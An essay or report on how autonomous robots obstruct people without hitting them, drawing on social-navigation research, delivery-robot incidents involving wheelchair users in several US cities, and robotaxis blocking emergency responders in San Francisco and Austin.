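More accurate prediction alone may not help much. *From Crowd Motion Prediction to Robot Navigation in Crowds* (Poddar, Mavrogiannis and Srinivasa, 2023) tested a self-balancing robot among people in a laboratory. The robot used either an advanced learned model of crowd movement or the simple assumption that people would keep their current speed and direction. The learned model's accuracy carried over to the real world, but it did not make the robot safer or more efficient.

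*Frozone* (2020) identifies a zone where a robot could freeze and get in pedestrians' way, and turns the robot away from it early. In scenarios with one nearby pedestrian, a version combined with a learned collision-avoidance method froze less often than earlier methods. According to the paper, however, a robot can't avoid freezing altogether without human cooperation.

The planner in *Human-Aware Navigation Planner for Diverse Human-Robot Contexts* (2021) makes the robot wait when a person is walking toward a door. The robot stays to one side, where nobody needs the space, until the person has gone through.

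The objection therefore works against a rule that forbids a robot from taking any space from anyone, but not against one that limits how much it takes and for how long. The building code's allowance for doors that swing into a corridor is a rule of the second kind. Under a similar rule, a robot could pass between two people who each moved 25 cm, but it couldn't stop and wait in the gap. Some crowds are so dense that a robot would have nowhere harmless to wait. It should probably not enter them, so it has to judge a crowd before reaching it.

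### How researchers score a robot's effect on others

In *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (2023), Anthony Francis and colleagues set out eight principles for robots that move among people: safety, comfort, legibility (people can tell what the robot is about to do), politeness, social competency, understanding other agents, proactivity, and behavior that suits the context. A robot that blocks a door would violate several of these principles, but researchers need numerical measures to compare robots.

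Common scores include how often the robot collides with something, whether and how quickly it reaches its destination, how close it comes to people, and how long it stays within their personal space. Researchers also ask people how comfortable they felt. A robot sent to the middle of a doorway could take the shortest path, touch nobody and stop there, while the people inside keep their distance. It would do very well on every score except perhaps comfort, even though it blocks the doorway.

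Tests built around particular situations are more likely to catch the problem. *A Protocol for Validating Social Navigation Policies* (2022) includes a narrow doorway, where the robot must wait outside if a person gets there first. But a robot that waits directly outside the door is in the way of a person coming out, so the test should also specify where the robot waits. The scenario only covers a robot passing through and doesn't test for one that parks in the doorway.

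Some researchers measure how long other people take to reach their destinations. This would detect a detour, but it can miss a closed route. For example, suppose nine people get through a door with a delay of 2 seconds each, and a robot then blocks it so that the tenth gives up. The average delay is still 2 seconds, because it includes only the people who arrived.

*Toward Benchmarking of Long-Term Spatio-Temporal Maps of Pedestrian Flows for Human-Aware Navigation* describes a more direct measure. While a robot patrolled the hall of a university building, people were asked, on sheets of paper near its stopping points, to tear off a tag if the robot had forced them to avoid it. This counts effects on bystanders, including people who never came close to a collision. It probably undercounts these effects, because people in a hurry are the least likely to stop and take a tag.

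None of these scores directly measures whether a route is closed. The empowerment metric from the simulations comes closer in principle, but it was calculated only one step ahead. Researchers could more easily borrow from building codes and record the clear width beside the robot, how long that width stayed below a set minimum, and whether the people affected had another route. They could calculate all of this from the robot's position data and a building map, even if nobody tried to get past.

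### Robots that lead people away from an exit

A robot can also deprive people of an exit without blocking it. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, Paul Robinette and colleagues (2016) had participants follow a robot to a room, where they did an unrelated task. The robot guided half of them badly on the way. The researchers then set off a fire alarm and filled the hallway with artificial smoke. According to the Georgia Tech Research Institute, the robot pointed toward an exit at the back of the building instead of the marked door participants had used to enter.

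All 26 participants followed the robot, including those who had just seen it make mistakes. In a smaller follow-up, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people didn't leave the way they had come in. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* reports that furniture blocked the way into the room. The researchers found that people stopped following the robot only if it made errors during the emergency itself, and even then some continued.

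Some participants may have known that they weren't in danger or thought that the experiment required them to follow the robot. Other experiments also suggest that trust depends on the situation. Robinette, Howard and Wagner note in *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair* (2015) that in their earlier work, a single mistake could greatly reduce people's trust in a robot.

Other people can also influence whether someone follows a robot. In the simulated emergency in *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2023), participants could follow either a robot or a crowd running toward a different exit, and most followed the crowd. In a similar simulation, Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, found that people were more likely to follow the robot if it explained its directions. An explanation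 would help if the robot was right, but a confident one could make a mistaken robot more dangerous.

Measures of other people's options differ in whether they count a loss caused by a mistaken belief. The familiar exit stayed open when the robot pointed the wrong way, so a person's empowerment didn't fall. Heitzig and Potham's measure could show a loss, because it depends on how likely a person is to succeed given how they actually behave. In a real fire, the mistaken belief could also lead to a physical loss, because smoke might block the door a person came in by before they discovered that the dark room had no exit.

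*Beyond Collision Avoidance* (2026) argues for robots that stay out of the way in an evacuation instead of guiding people, partly because people can overtrust robot guides. *Socially-Aware Autonomous Doorway Traversal and Payload Delivery for Emergency Assistance* proposes a more active role: pressing the accessible door buttons ahead of evacuees. That would make the route easier to use without telling people where to go, but the robot would have to reach each door before the crowd and then move out of the way.

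### Whether a robot should start an interaction

A robot that greets a passerby takes away at least their chance to walk past undisturbed. *In the Wild HRI Scenario* describes a robot that approached people in their offices without warning. Thirteen of them refused to interact with it. One put his headphones back on, but the people in one office were very angry to find the robot in their doorway.

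Some studies aim to make people stop. *Behavioral Assessment of a Humanoid Robot When Attracting Pedestrians in a Mall* describes a humanoid placed in a shopping mall corridor for six hours a day to see whether it could get pedestrians to stop and stay until it had delivered its message. A notice told visitors about the experiment, and they could ask to be removed from the recordings. This protected their data, but it isn't the same as agreeing beforehand to be approached.

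Meng and Cruz (2026), in *Initiation Safety*, argue that a robot needs a separate safety check before its first social action that is hard to undo, such as a greeting, an uninvited grasp or a step into someone's space. They built such a check for a humanoid at a doorway. The robot continually calculates an engagement score from where a person is looking, whether they are speaking, whether they are approaching and how long they stay. It then goes through up to four stages:

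- If someone is nearby, it stays still.
- If the person makes brief eye contact, it turns its head toward them.
- If they keep paying attention and don't walk away, it turns its body toward them.
- If they stay for several seconds, it keeps facing them.

The robot may speak only if it has reached at least the third of these stages and the score is above a threshold, which the operator can set higher in a clinic than in a shop. The language model that generates the conversation runs only after this check, so it has no control over whether the robot starts a conversation.

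Meng and Cruz compared the method with a simple threshold by replaying one recorded encounter. With the threshold alone, the robot would have spoken after about 3 seconds. With the new check, it would have waited about 10. They propose a study in which participants would approach the doorway while on the phone, in conversation or open to talking, but they report no results from participants, so they have not shown that people prefer the later greeting.

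The check currently covers only speech, though Meng and Cruz plan to extend it to reaching and approaching. It could also misread a person whose way the robot is blocking at a doorway. Someone waiting to get past would probably look at the robot, face it and stay nearby for several seconds, and the robot treats these signs as openness to conversation. It might then ask "May I help?" when it should move. A robot in a doorway should therefore check whether the person has room to pass before checking whether they want to talk.

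## Field reports: delivery robots on sidewalks

Delivery robots have obstructed pedestrians in several cities, and the best-documented cases involve people in wheelchairs or on mobility scooters.

### Pittsburgh, 2019

On October 21, 2019, Emily Ackerman, then a doctoral student, was crossing a busy four-lane street at the University of Pittsburgh in a power wheelchair. A knee-high Starship Technologies robot was stopped on the curb ramp on the far side. Ackerman wrote in CityLab (2019) that the robot didn't cross with the other pedestrians and was still on the ramp as the walk signal ended. The traffic light turned green while she was in the street. She got out of the street by driving up the curb beside the ramp, which causes a painful jolt and could have left her stuck halfway.

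Accounts differ on how much of the ramp the robot covered. A local radio report, quoted by the news site The Spoon, described it as blocking the only accessible entrance to the sidewalk. Fast Company, quoted in Axios' *Sidewalk robots get legal rights as "pedestrians"*, wrote that it "partially blocked" the ramp. Even a partial blockage may stop a wheelchair user, because half a ramp can be too narrow for the chair.

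According to Ackerman, Starship's robots waited on curb ramps until they could cross. In a tweet reproduced by Food On Demand, she wrote that if the robot doesn't sense a safe moment to cross before the light changes, the person it is blocking stays in moving traffic. A robot that is more cautious about traffic will therefore block the ramp for longer. The robot probably also needed the ramp less than she did, since Starship's robots can move their wheel pairs separately, which helps them get over curbs (Pelikan, Reeves and Cantarutti, 2024, *Encountering Autonomous Robots on Public Streets*).

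The university paused its tests the same day, as The Pitt News reported in *Pitt pauses testing of Starship robots due to safety concerns* (2019). Another wheelchair user, Alisa Grishman, had already said that a Starship robot blocked her on a sidewalk earlier that month. Schackner (2019) reported on November 1, in *After food-delivery robots were benched, Pitt tests putting them back*, that testing had resumed the week before. Starship had adjusted its software, and the university declared the service operational in January 2020.

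*Co-designing Accessible Public Robots* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports that some people accused Ackerman of "whining", since she "was not hit by a car". Her critics were applying the same narrow definition of harm as the safety standards, under which she had not been harmed.

### West Hollywood, 2025

On September 12, 2025, Mark Chaney, who has cerebral palsy, was riding a mobility scooter in West Hollywood when a Serve Robotics robot kept swerving into his path. In Fox Business' *Man with cerebral palsy films delivery robot colliding with mobility scooter*, Chaney said that when he finally got past, the robot cut him off and stopped, and his scooter hit it. He said the robot then "backed into me".

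Serve accepted much of this account, but attributed the movements that Chaney thought looked intentional to a failed attempt to give way. In a statement quoted in Disability Scoop's *A Delivery Robot Collided With A Man With Cerebral Palsy* (2025), the company said the system meant to predict pedestrians' intentions and yield to them "instead caused the robot to impede their way". The robot then sensed a pedestrian close by and stopped completely, which Serve calls its fail-safe state.

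Two people who meet in a corridor sometimes step to the same side, but they usually sort it out with a word or a gesture. Chaney had no such way to settle it with the robot, which fell back on stopping in front of a scooter that was speeding up to get around it. The robot's two protective behaviors, yielding and stopping, therefore both contributed to the collision.

Chaney's video drew more than 26 million views in under two weeks. Some commenters accused him of staging the incident to win a lawsuit, and he received death threats. He asked Serve to set up an accessibility council, and the company promised to improve the robots' navigation.

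West Hollywood began in 2020 by allowing three robots for three months, each with a human chaperone. In 2021 it added rules that, among other things, barred the robots from substandard sidewalks (WEHOonline, 2024). By autumn 2025 the city was considering an expansion, and staff encouraged its Disabilities Advisory Board to raise concerns about it at public meetings, according to city minutes (City of West Hollywood, 2025).

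### Chicago, 2025 and 2026

Chicago approved a robot delivery pilot program in 2022. One aim was to find out whether robots could replace vehicle trips "without inconveniencing other sidewalk users", according to CBS News' *Hundreds of Chicago residents sign petition to pause robot delivery pilot program*. Coco Robotics began operating there in late 2024 and Serve in September 2025. Together they have about 100 robots in the city, according to GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from 'edge cases,' scientists say*.

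Chicago resident Josh Robertson started a petition after meeting a robot on a family walk and instinctively getting out of its way. He asked the city to pause the program until it released its safety and accessibility findings, held a public hearing and set clear rules. By December 8, 2025, more than 2,350 people had signed and over 350 had submitted incident reports, according to Axios' *Some Chicago residents want to pause delivery robots* (2025). The most common theme was obstruction, such as robots stopping in the middle of a sidewalk or crosswalk. Some reports came from people who use wheelchairs, walkers or crutches.

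Serve said it welcomed feedback, and Coco offered to meet Robertson. Both companies pointed out that their robots go no faster than 5 miles per hour and slow down near pedestrians. A speed limit makes collisions less dangerous, but it doesn't help someone who can't get past a stopped robot. In December the city added a category for robot complaints to 311, its non-emergency service line. Alderman Daniel La Spata refused to let the robots expand into the 1st Ward after overwhelmingly negative feedback from residents, as Wilkins reports in *You've Been Served*.

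On August 31, 2026, a runner filmed a cluster of Coco robots filling a sidewalk in the Lincoln Park neighborhood. In a statement carried in ABC7 Chicago's *Delivery robots clog Chicago sidewalk* (2026), Coco blamed a "deployment error" that made several robots change route at once as they left their station for the day. The company said it had cleared the robots "within minutes", corrected the routing problem and added safeguards.

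The Chicago Sun-Times (2026) had reported in March that a person always monitors each of Coco's robots remotely, but monitoring them individually evidently did not prevent the pile-up. Each robot may have been following a reasonable route, and the sidewalk may have filled only because they all arrived together. Robots can also crowd a sidewalk when nothing has gone wrong. In ABC7 Chicago's *Thousands sign petition to pause robot deliveries after alleged crashes*, a local man describes several robots waiting outside a Lincoln Park restaurant and taking up much of the sidewalk.

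### How pedestrians make room

Most encounters with delivery robots are much less dramatic. Pelikan and colleagues followed Starship robots through Milton Keynes and Northampton in England and recorded about 12 hours of video. Most people paid the robots little attention but constantly made room for them. Two people walking side by side moved into single file and squeezed past a lamppost. Another person twisted sideways and lifted a bag out of the way. A restaurant worker who was about to put a traffic cone in front of an open basement door waited until a robot passed.

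Pelikan and colleagues call this "accommodation work" and argue that the robots could not complete their deliveries without it. They caution that making room for a robot doesn't mean accepting it. In one clip, a robot's obstacle avoidance made it brake abruptly at some markings on the ground, nearly tripping the person walking behind it.

Studies in the United States have found similar behavior. Marohn recorded 25 encounters in West Hollywood to see how pedestrians veered, slowed or stopped, but considered the sample too small for firm conclusions. *Sharing the Sidewalk* (Weinberg, Dwyer and colleagues, 2023) reports observations of a pilot in Pittsburgh, where robots that got stuck sometimes blocked part of the sidewalk.

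Many of these adjustments, such as turning sideways to become narrower or hopping off a curb for a moment, are impossible in a wheelchair. Han and colleagues interviewed 15 people with mobility disabilities, most of them wheelchair users, and showed them videos and pictures of robots. Ten described what they might have to do if a robot didn't make way, such as backing up, leaving the sidewalk or changing their route. One worried about sinking into wet grass, and another asked whether they would be able to get back onto the sidewalk after leaving it.

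The participants weren't fully reassured by a robot stopping to let them pass. Three pointed out that it might stop in their wheelchair's path, and steering around it takes time and effort, especially in a manual chair. Fourteen of the 15 reacted negatively to a picture of several robots on one sidewalk. Two said they would hesitate even though there was space between the robots, because they couldn't easily judge whether the gap was wide enough or predict how the robots would move. A robot that leaves the required clear width can therefore still deter someone from passing.

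These interviews mostly record what people expected to happen, so they can't establish how robots behave. Of the participants, 80% were interested in using delivery robots themselves. Participants also wanted a voice command or button that would make a robot leave the sidewalk, and instructions for passersby on how to move one that had broken down.

Voice commands and spoken warnings don't work for everyone, and someone who can neither see nor hear a robot depends on it to move. Haben Girma, a deafblind lawyer and disability rights advocate, was traveling with her guide dog when she encountered a robot that stayed where it was. Girma (2020) describes hoping that it would detect a pedestrian and roll away. The dog, which had no training for robots, sat down.

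Coco now shares data from its delivery robots with BlindSquare, an app for blind people, so that the app can warn users in real time about obstacles the robots detect, as Gioino reports in *Your delivery robot will now offer the blind real-time, on-the-ground eyes* (2026). The warnings could help users avoid construction work or a fallen branch, but they would help users avoid the robots themselves only if the data included each robot's position.

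Robots and wheelchair users get in each other's way partly because they need similar routes. In a six-month test of Kiwibot delivery robots in several cities, researchers found that the robots struggled with many of the same sidewalk barriers as pedestrians, according to Streetsblog SF (2022). Where only one strip of a broken sidewalk is smooth, both will have to use it.

The roboticists Han and colleagues interviewed said that companies often consider accessibility only after problems arise. The cases in Pittsburgh and West Hollywood fit that description, because the companies announced changes after a disabled person publicized an incident.

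### Why an average hides the harm

Suppose a robot waits ten minutes for an order on a wide sidewalk while 200 people go by. If it waits in the middle, everybody can get around it, and each loses 3 seconds. If it waits on a curb ramp, 199 people step over the curb and lose no time, but one wheelchair user has to go back to another ramp and loses 5 minutes.

| Where the robot waits | Total delay | Average delay | Longest delay |
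|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of the sidewalk | 600 seconds | 3 seconds | 3 seconds |
| Curb ramp | 300 seconds | 1.5 seconds | 300 seconds |

An operator who wanted to minimize the average delay would park the robot on the ramp. Parking in the middle of the sidewalk would produce a lower average only if more than two of the 200 people needed the ramp. An operator who wanted to minimize the longest delay, or who gave extra weight to people with few options, would park in the middle of the sidewalk.

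Delay times, even the longest, don't measure danger. Ackerman may have lost less than a minute in Pittsburgh, but she spent it in front of traffic that had a green light. A record of obstructions should therefore include where the person had to wait.

People who stay away are also hard to count. One of Han and colleagues' participants said she might stop if she met a line of robots near a curb ramp, even if she had something urgent to do. If wheelchair users start avoiding a street because of its robots, an observer there will see fewer conflicts, and the street will appear to have improved.

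### From news reports to a count

A news report with video can establish that a particular obstruction happened. A company's statement is especially good evidence when it goes against the company's interests, as Serve's did. News reports are a much less reliable guide to how common obstruction is, because a robot that blocks a ramp seldom makes the news unless someone films it. They often can't settle disputed details either. GovTech's *Food Delivery Robots Shatter Bus Shelters in Chicago* describes a man who said he tripped over a Serve robot and needed stitches. Serve replied that he walked away with no visible marks, but it later processed a claim on his behalf.

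Official figures can be just as hard to interpret. Coco and Serve covered nearly 30,000 miles of Chicago sidewalk in 2025 and reported only a handful of safety incidents. If a handful means five, that is one every 6,000 miles. People had submitted 350 reports through Robertson's petition by early December, or about one every 86 miles, which is 70 times the companies' rate.

Neither figure measures how often robots obstruct people. The permit requires companies to report injuries, so a blocked ramp may not appear in their figures. City records do include a robot that someone had to recover from a canal and three that people flipped over. The petition's reports are voluntary, cover collisions as well as obstructions, and may describe the same event more than once. But most people who have to step around a robot probably never report it.

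Miles are also a poor basis for comparison, because a robot that spends an hour blocking the sidewalk outside a restaurant adds nothing to its mileage. A more useful measure would be how many minutes per operating hour robots spend standing on ramps or leaving too little room to pass. The companies could probably work this out. Every Coco robot has five cameras that record constantly, and both companies say they review video when somebody reports a safety problem.

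Shared bikes and scooters obstruct the same ramps, and cities have had longer to deal with them. Bennett, Ackerman and colleagues (2021), in *Accessibility and The Crowded Sidewalk*, interviewed 24 people, including disabled residents, city officials and company employees. In 2017, Seattle allowed three companies to deploy up to 4,000 bikes each without docking stations, for a total of up to 12,000, or 120 times the number of robots in Chicago. The interviewees didn't recall anyone explicitly considering how bikes without parking instructions might affect access to public space. In August, West Hollywood introduced rules requiring riders to leave shared bikes and scooters in designated places, partly to improve accessibility (City of West Hollywood, 2026). A similar rule might work better for robots, because it wouldn't depend on thousands of riders remembering it.

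A parking audit shows how to count obstructions fairly. An observer walks the same blocks at set times and records every parked scooter, bike and car, including those in nobody's way. The observer can then calculate what share of them block a route, which isn't possible from complaints alone. An audit of robots would also have to record how long each one stood still, since a robot may leave before the observer comes back.

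The audit should include cars. Ali Kashani, Serve's chief executive, argues that every robot delivery replaces a car trip. If he is right, and if delivery drivers often stop across curb ramps, robots could reduce total obstruction even though they cause some themselves. But the benefit could go to people other than those the robots obstruct. For example, a robot might free a ramp on one street and block a wheelchair user on another.

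### Protests and arrests

Some residents have resisted the robots more directly. Activists in Los Angeles film them in awkward positions or after passersby have knocked them over, according to 404 Media. One participant in Han and colleagues' study said they might knock over a robot that was in the way. This could make things worse for the next person, because a robot lying on its side can't drive away. Toronto banned delivery robots from sidewalks and bike lanes in 2021.

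In October 2026, police in Philadelphia arrested Carolyn Marvin, a 78-year-old retired professor, for standing in front of a delivery robot operated by Avride. *78-Year-Old Woman Hauled Off In Handcuffs After Blocking Delivery Robot* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that officers ordered her to move and charged her with disorderly conduct when she refused. Marvin plans to contest the charge, arguing that the First Amendment protects her right to demonstrate on a sidewalk.

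Marvin was protesting the loss of delivery workers' jobs, so her case isn't evidence that robots block pedestrians. It is still relevant because police could order her out of the robot's way and arrest her when she stayed, while nobody at the curb in Pittsburgh could order the robot off the ramp.

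## Field reports: robotaxis and emergency access

Driverless taxis, or *robotaxis*, are the best-documented case of machines that obstruct people without hitting them, partly because firefighters write reports about vehicles that interfere with their work. Firefighters and police officers have the authority to clear a street, but even they have struggled to move robotaxis out of their way. The people most at risk are often several streets away, waiting for a fire engine or an ambulance.

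### San Francisco in 2023

In 2023, two companies were running hundreds of driverless cars in San Francisco: Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, and Cruise, then part of General Motors. City officials opposed their plans to expand. Nicholson, Luttropp and colleagues (2023), in *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders*, told the state commission deciding the matter that the fire department had logged about 50 written reports of interference that year. They listed five types of incident:

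- a car stops in the way of a crew traveling to an emergency
- a car stops where it blocks the way into or out of a fire station
- a car hits, or nearly hits, firefighters or their equipment
- a car drives into the middle of a fire department operation
- a car drives unpredictably near an emergency scene

The first two types are obstructions with no collision. The others can turn into obstructions, as happened in January when a Cruise car stopped on top of a fire hose. Firefighters took several minutes to reach an operator through the car's intercom and several more to get the car moved. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, published the reports and counted 55 by August 8.

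Some of the clearest cases of blocked access happened at fire stations. On June 5, a Waymo car kept Engine 2 inside its station during a serious call, and a firefighter wrote that the car took over 2 minutes to move. Two days later, a driverless car blocked the same engine, and getting the car into manual mode took over 8 minutes. At another station, a Waymo car stopped behind a fire truck that was backing in. The company's attendant told a firefighter over the intercom that neither of them could move the car. The fire truck eventually drove around the block to let the car leave, much as pedestrians make room for delivery robots.

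Firefighters also need space to work at the scene, and in two cases an open lane past a robotaxi would not have given them enough. On July 14, a Cruise car outside a burning, occupied apartment building blocked both places where a crew could have put its aerial ladder. The crew waited 30 seconds, but the car did not move. In August, a Waymo car parked between a fire engine and a burning vehicle, so firefighters had to walk around it with a charged hose.

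These reports are good evidence that the incidents happened, since firefighters wrote them as part of their job and gave places and dates. They are weaker evidence that incidents were increasing. Most date from May onward, when the companies were increasing their activity, but crews may also have become more likely to report incidents, especially after the department gave the reports their own title, "Autonomous Vehicle Incident", in June.

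### The ambulance on August 14

On August 10, 2023, the commission allowed both companies to charge for rides at all hours. Four days later, an ambulance crew treated a critically injured pedestrian near two stopped Cruise cars. PopSci's *Self-driving taxis blocked an ambulance and the patient died* gives both sides' accounts.

The fire department said the cars occupied two lanes of a four-lane, one-way street, and a police car in another lane had to move before the ambulance could leave. It concluded in its report that the delay, "no matter how minimal", contributed to the patient's poor outcome. Cruise denied this, saying the ambulance left as soon as the patient was on board and had a clear path, which another ambulance used.

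In footage that Cruise gave to The New York Times, the ambulance steered around a Cruise car about 90 seconds after the crew had loaded the patient. The cars therefore delayed its departure by at most 90 seconds after loading, and the crew may have spent some of that time on ordinary preparation. The footage doesn't show whether any delay affected the outcome for someone so badly hurt. The case is weak evidence that an obstruction contributed to a death, but it shows how stopped cars can force an ambulance to rely on whatever gap remains.

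Later that week, a Cruise car collided with a fire truck, injuring a passenger. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) then asked Cruise to halve its San Francisco fleet (Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin, *Bay Area Lawmakers Want Cruise and Waymo To Turn Over Safety Data*, 2023). One collision had prompted a restriction within days, but dozens of reports of interference had not stopped the commission from approving the expansion.

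### How a cautious stop closes a road

A robotaxi's software sometimes can't find an action it rates as safe enough, for example at a dark traffic light or when an officer is waving. The car may then pause and request help from a remote employee. If that fails, it usually stops in a minimal risk condition.

A stopped car is less likely to hit something, but it can block the road for everyone else. Suppose that pulling ten meters forward into a driveway carries a one-in-a-million chance of a scraped bumper, while staying put carries none. A system that counts only its own collisions will stay put, however long a fire engine has been waiting behind it. Side-effect penalties have a similar flaw when they assign no penalty to doing nothing.

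A robotaxi can detect a siren correctly and still respond in the wrong way. Mariano Elias of the San Francisco Fire Department told reporters that engines have ended up "nose to nose" with Waymo cars that registered the siren and stopped. A human driver facing the engine could back up or follow a shouted instruction. ABC7 San Francisco's *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response* (2026) also quotes Elias as saying that the codes firefighters can scan on a Waymo car to report a problem work only some of the time. In 2023, Nicholson and colleagues called eye contact, gestures and conversation much faster than the companies' substitutes for them.

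In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Smith argues that the minimal risk condition needs a "floor", a minimum standard for where and how a car may stop. Smith has pushed to add one to SAE J3016, the industry standard that sorts automated driving into levels. A level 4 car can deal with its own failures, while a level 3 car may need a person to take over. Smith says a car that simply pauses in an active lane, where a human driver would not, should arguably count as level 3. Under such a standard, a company could not describe its cars as level 4 if they routinely waited for help in the middle of an intersection.

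### The blackout of December 20, 2025

That Saturday, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. More than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at dark intersections or in traffic lanes, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. At least three cars directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire.

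Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) gives the company's explanation. Its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a remote employee a request to confirm that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, which is fewer than five for every car that stalled. The outage caused a spike in requests, and the resulting backlog delayed responses and added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced the confirmations "out of an abundance of caution" when it had far fewer cars.

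Such a backlog can grow quickly. For example, if 1,500 cars each send one request at about the same time and 50 employees take a minute to answer each one, the last car waits 30 minutes. If employees answer requests in order of arrival, a car blocking an ambulance has to wait behind cars that are blocking no one. In images of the blackout, Smith also saw robotaxis blocking other robotaxis, so a car that had received its answer might still have been unable to move. Waymo would not tell the city how many remote employees it has for each car, so the real waiting times may have been quite different.

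Before Waymo published its account, Smith had suggested three possible explanations. The cars might have lost their wireless connection, their software might have rejected every suggestion from the remote employees, or the company might have mishandled a flood of requests. Waymo's account fits the third best, though it doesn't rule out the others for individual cars.

The surge also slowed Waymo's emergency hotline, so responders had trouble reaching the people who could have cleared the road. One 911 operator waited 53 minutes on the line, according to WIRED's *Emergency First Responders Say Waymos Are Getting Worse*. A safeguard that depends on phoning the company is least reliable when many vehicles fail at once.

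Waymo eventually suspended service, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves. It promised to give the cars information about regional outages so that they could cross dark intersections "more decisively". It also promised to revise its emergency procedures and its training for responders. At a city hearing in March 2026, its representatives apologized and described further changes, including more training for hotline staff and a system for handling the most urgent problems first. They declined to say how long the disabled cars had blocked traffic.

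### Why alternative routes disappear together

An ambulance can usually go around one stopped car. Suppose three streets lead to a hospital, and a stalled robotaxi blocks each one 1% of the time. If the blockages are independent, all three streets are blocked at once one-millionth of the time (0.01³). But if every blockage comes from the same citywide fault, all three are blocked at once 1% of the time, or 10,000 times as often. Each street is blocked 1% of the time in both cases, so statistics on individual streets would not show the difference.

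Building codes require distance between exits so that one fire is less likely to block them all. Distance between robotaxis gives much less protection against a software fault, because cars at opposite ends of a city run the same software and depend on the same remote staff.

Causes other than a power cut can also stop many robotaxis at once. On March 31, 2026, at least 100 robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped in the middle of roads in Wuhan. Caixin Global (2026) reports that the first calls to police came at 8:57 p.m. and that police suspected a system failure. According to GDN Online, police said passengers could get out safely, but an officer acknowledged that some hesitated because of heavy traffic. Gioino (2026) describes passengers trapped for up to two hours, with some cars stalled on overpasses and elevated roads. These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because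 passengers who can open the door may still have no safe way to leave a car on a busy elevated road.

Some shared causes are easier to foresee. During the Fourth of July holiday in 2026, several Waymo cars in San Francisco ran out of battery power, and crews had to tow them to clear traffic. Waymo reduced its Bay Area fleet before heavy rain expected on November 18, then paused service at around 11 a.m. that day. One car still blocked a flooded intersection and another broke down elsewhere, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that several cars caused traffic jams. Having fewer cars on the road probably limited the disruption, but a company can't take that precaution before an unexpected event such as a substation fire.

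### Austin, March 2026

Just before 2 a.m. on March 1, 2026, a gunman opened fire near a bar in downtown Austin, Texas. About eight minutes after the first emergency call, a Waymo car stopped in the middle of Nueces Street in front of an ambulance, which had to take another route. Axios' *Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting* (2026) reports that the car was on its way to pick up a passenger, and that Waymo and the ambulance service confirmed what a bystander's video showed. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the car blocked the street for about a minute.

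A second obstruction received less attention. Firefighters had set up a corridor for ambulances, but four or five Waymo cars stopped in a line at one end of it, and ambulances queued behind them. The Austin Chronicle reports that firefighters and police tried for several minutes to wave the cars on, while the traffic light went through several cycles. The cars moved only after responders contacted Waymo's remote staff.

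City officials said the blockage on Nueces Street did not affect patient care. The ambulance service had other crews there within 57 seconds and sent more than 20 units, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin 6th Street shooting*. The outcome therefore depended on the ambulance service's spare capacity, and the same one-minute stop could have mattered a great deal if only one ambulance had been available.

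Waymo briefed officials privately and did not attend the public meeting about the incident in April. It told the Austin Chronicle that it had answered all questions and that the confidential briefing covered the event, lessons learned and planned improvements to its emergency procedures. The public therefore has no detailed explanation from Waymo of this incident, although it has one for the blackout. City staff expected the company to keep its cars about 1,000 feet from a major emergency, but the avoidance zone it set up that night was much smaller.

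Austin police had noticed since July 2023 that driverless cars followed traffic lights more reliably than officers' directions. In November 2026, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its cars because they might not stay stopped when an officer signaled them to. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the company was still working on a remedy. In Austin, the cars had made the opposite error, staying still when officers waved them on. Making the cars stop more readily for gestures could fix the fault in the recall but worsen the one in Austin.

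In July, NHTSA (2026), the US road safety agency, wrote to developers about a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with emergency responders. It rejected the excuse that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases". A week later, the agency had not opened a formal safety investigation, and Waymo declined to comment, according to Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026). San Francisco was meanwhile drafting a fee to recover its costs when a driverless car impedes an emergency response.

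### Fewer crashes, different losses

The case for robotaxis is that they crash less. Waymo reports that over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse, and 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) also quotes Bryan Reimer, an MIT researcher, who cautions that the software and cars have kept changing while those miles accumulated.

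The company made these comparisons itself, but differences this large would be hard to dismiss even if the true figures were somewhat lower. The comparisons also barely measure obstruction, since an ambulance that waits 40 minutes behind a stalled car doesn't count as a crash. A CNN investigation, summarized in Maxwell's (2026) *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones*, found that the cars may reduce many of the risks of human driving while creating other problems, including disruption to emergency services.

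To weigh the crashes prevented against the emergency vehicles blocked, we would need to know how often a blockage leads to an injury. Suppose a fleet prevents 10 injury crashes a month and blocks an emergency vehicle 20 times. It still reduces injuries overall unless at least half of those blockages cause an injury of similar severity, which seems unlikely. On these invented numbers, banning the fleet would be a mistake, but a city has options besides banning it or leaving it as it is. Cars could choose better places to stop while driving just as carefully, and companies could hire enough remote staff for days when many cars need help at once.

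Some fixes may involve a trade-off. Waymo's cars request confirmation from a remote employee to avoid entering an intersection at the wrong moment, so fewer requests could mean fewer blocked streets but slightly more crashes. The size of the trade-off depends on how often the employee's answer prevents a mistake, which Waymo's account doesn't include.

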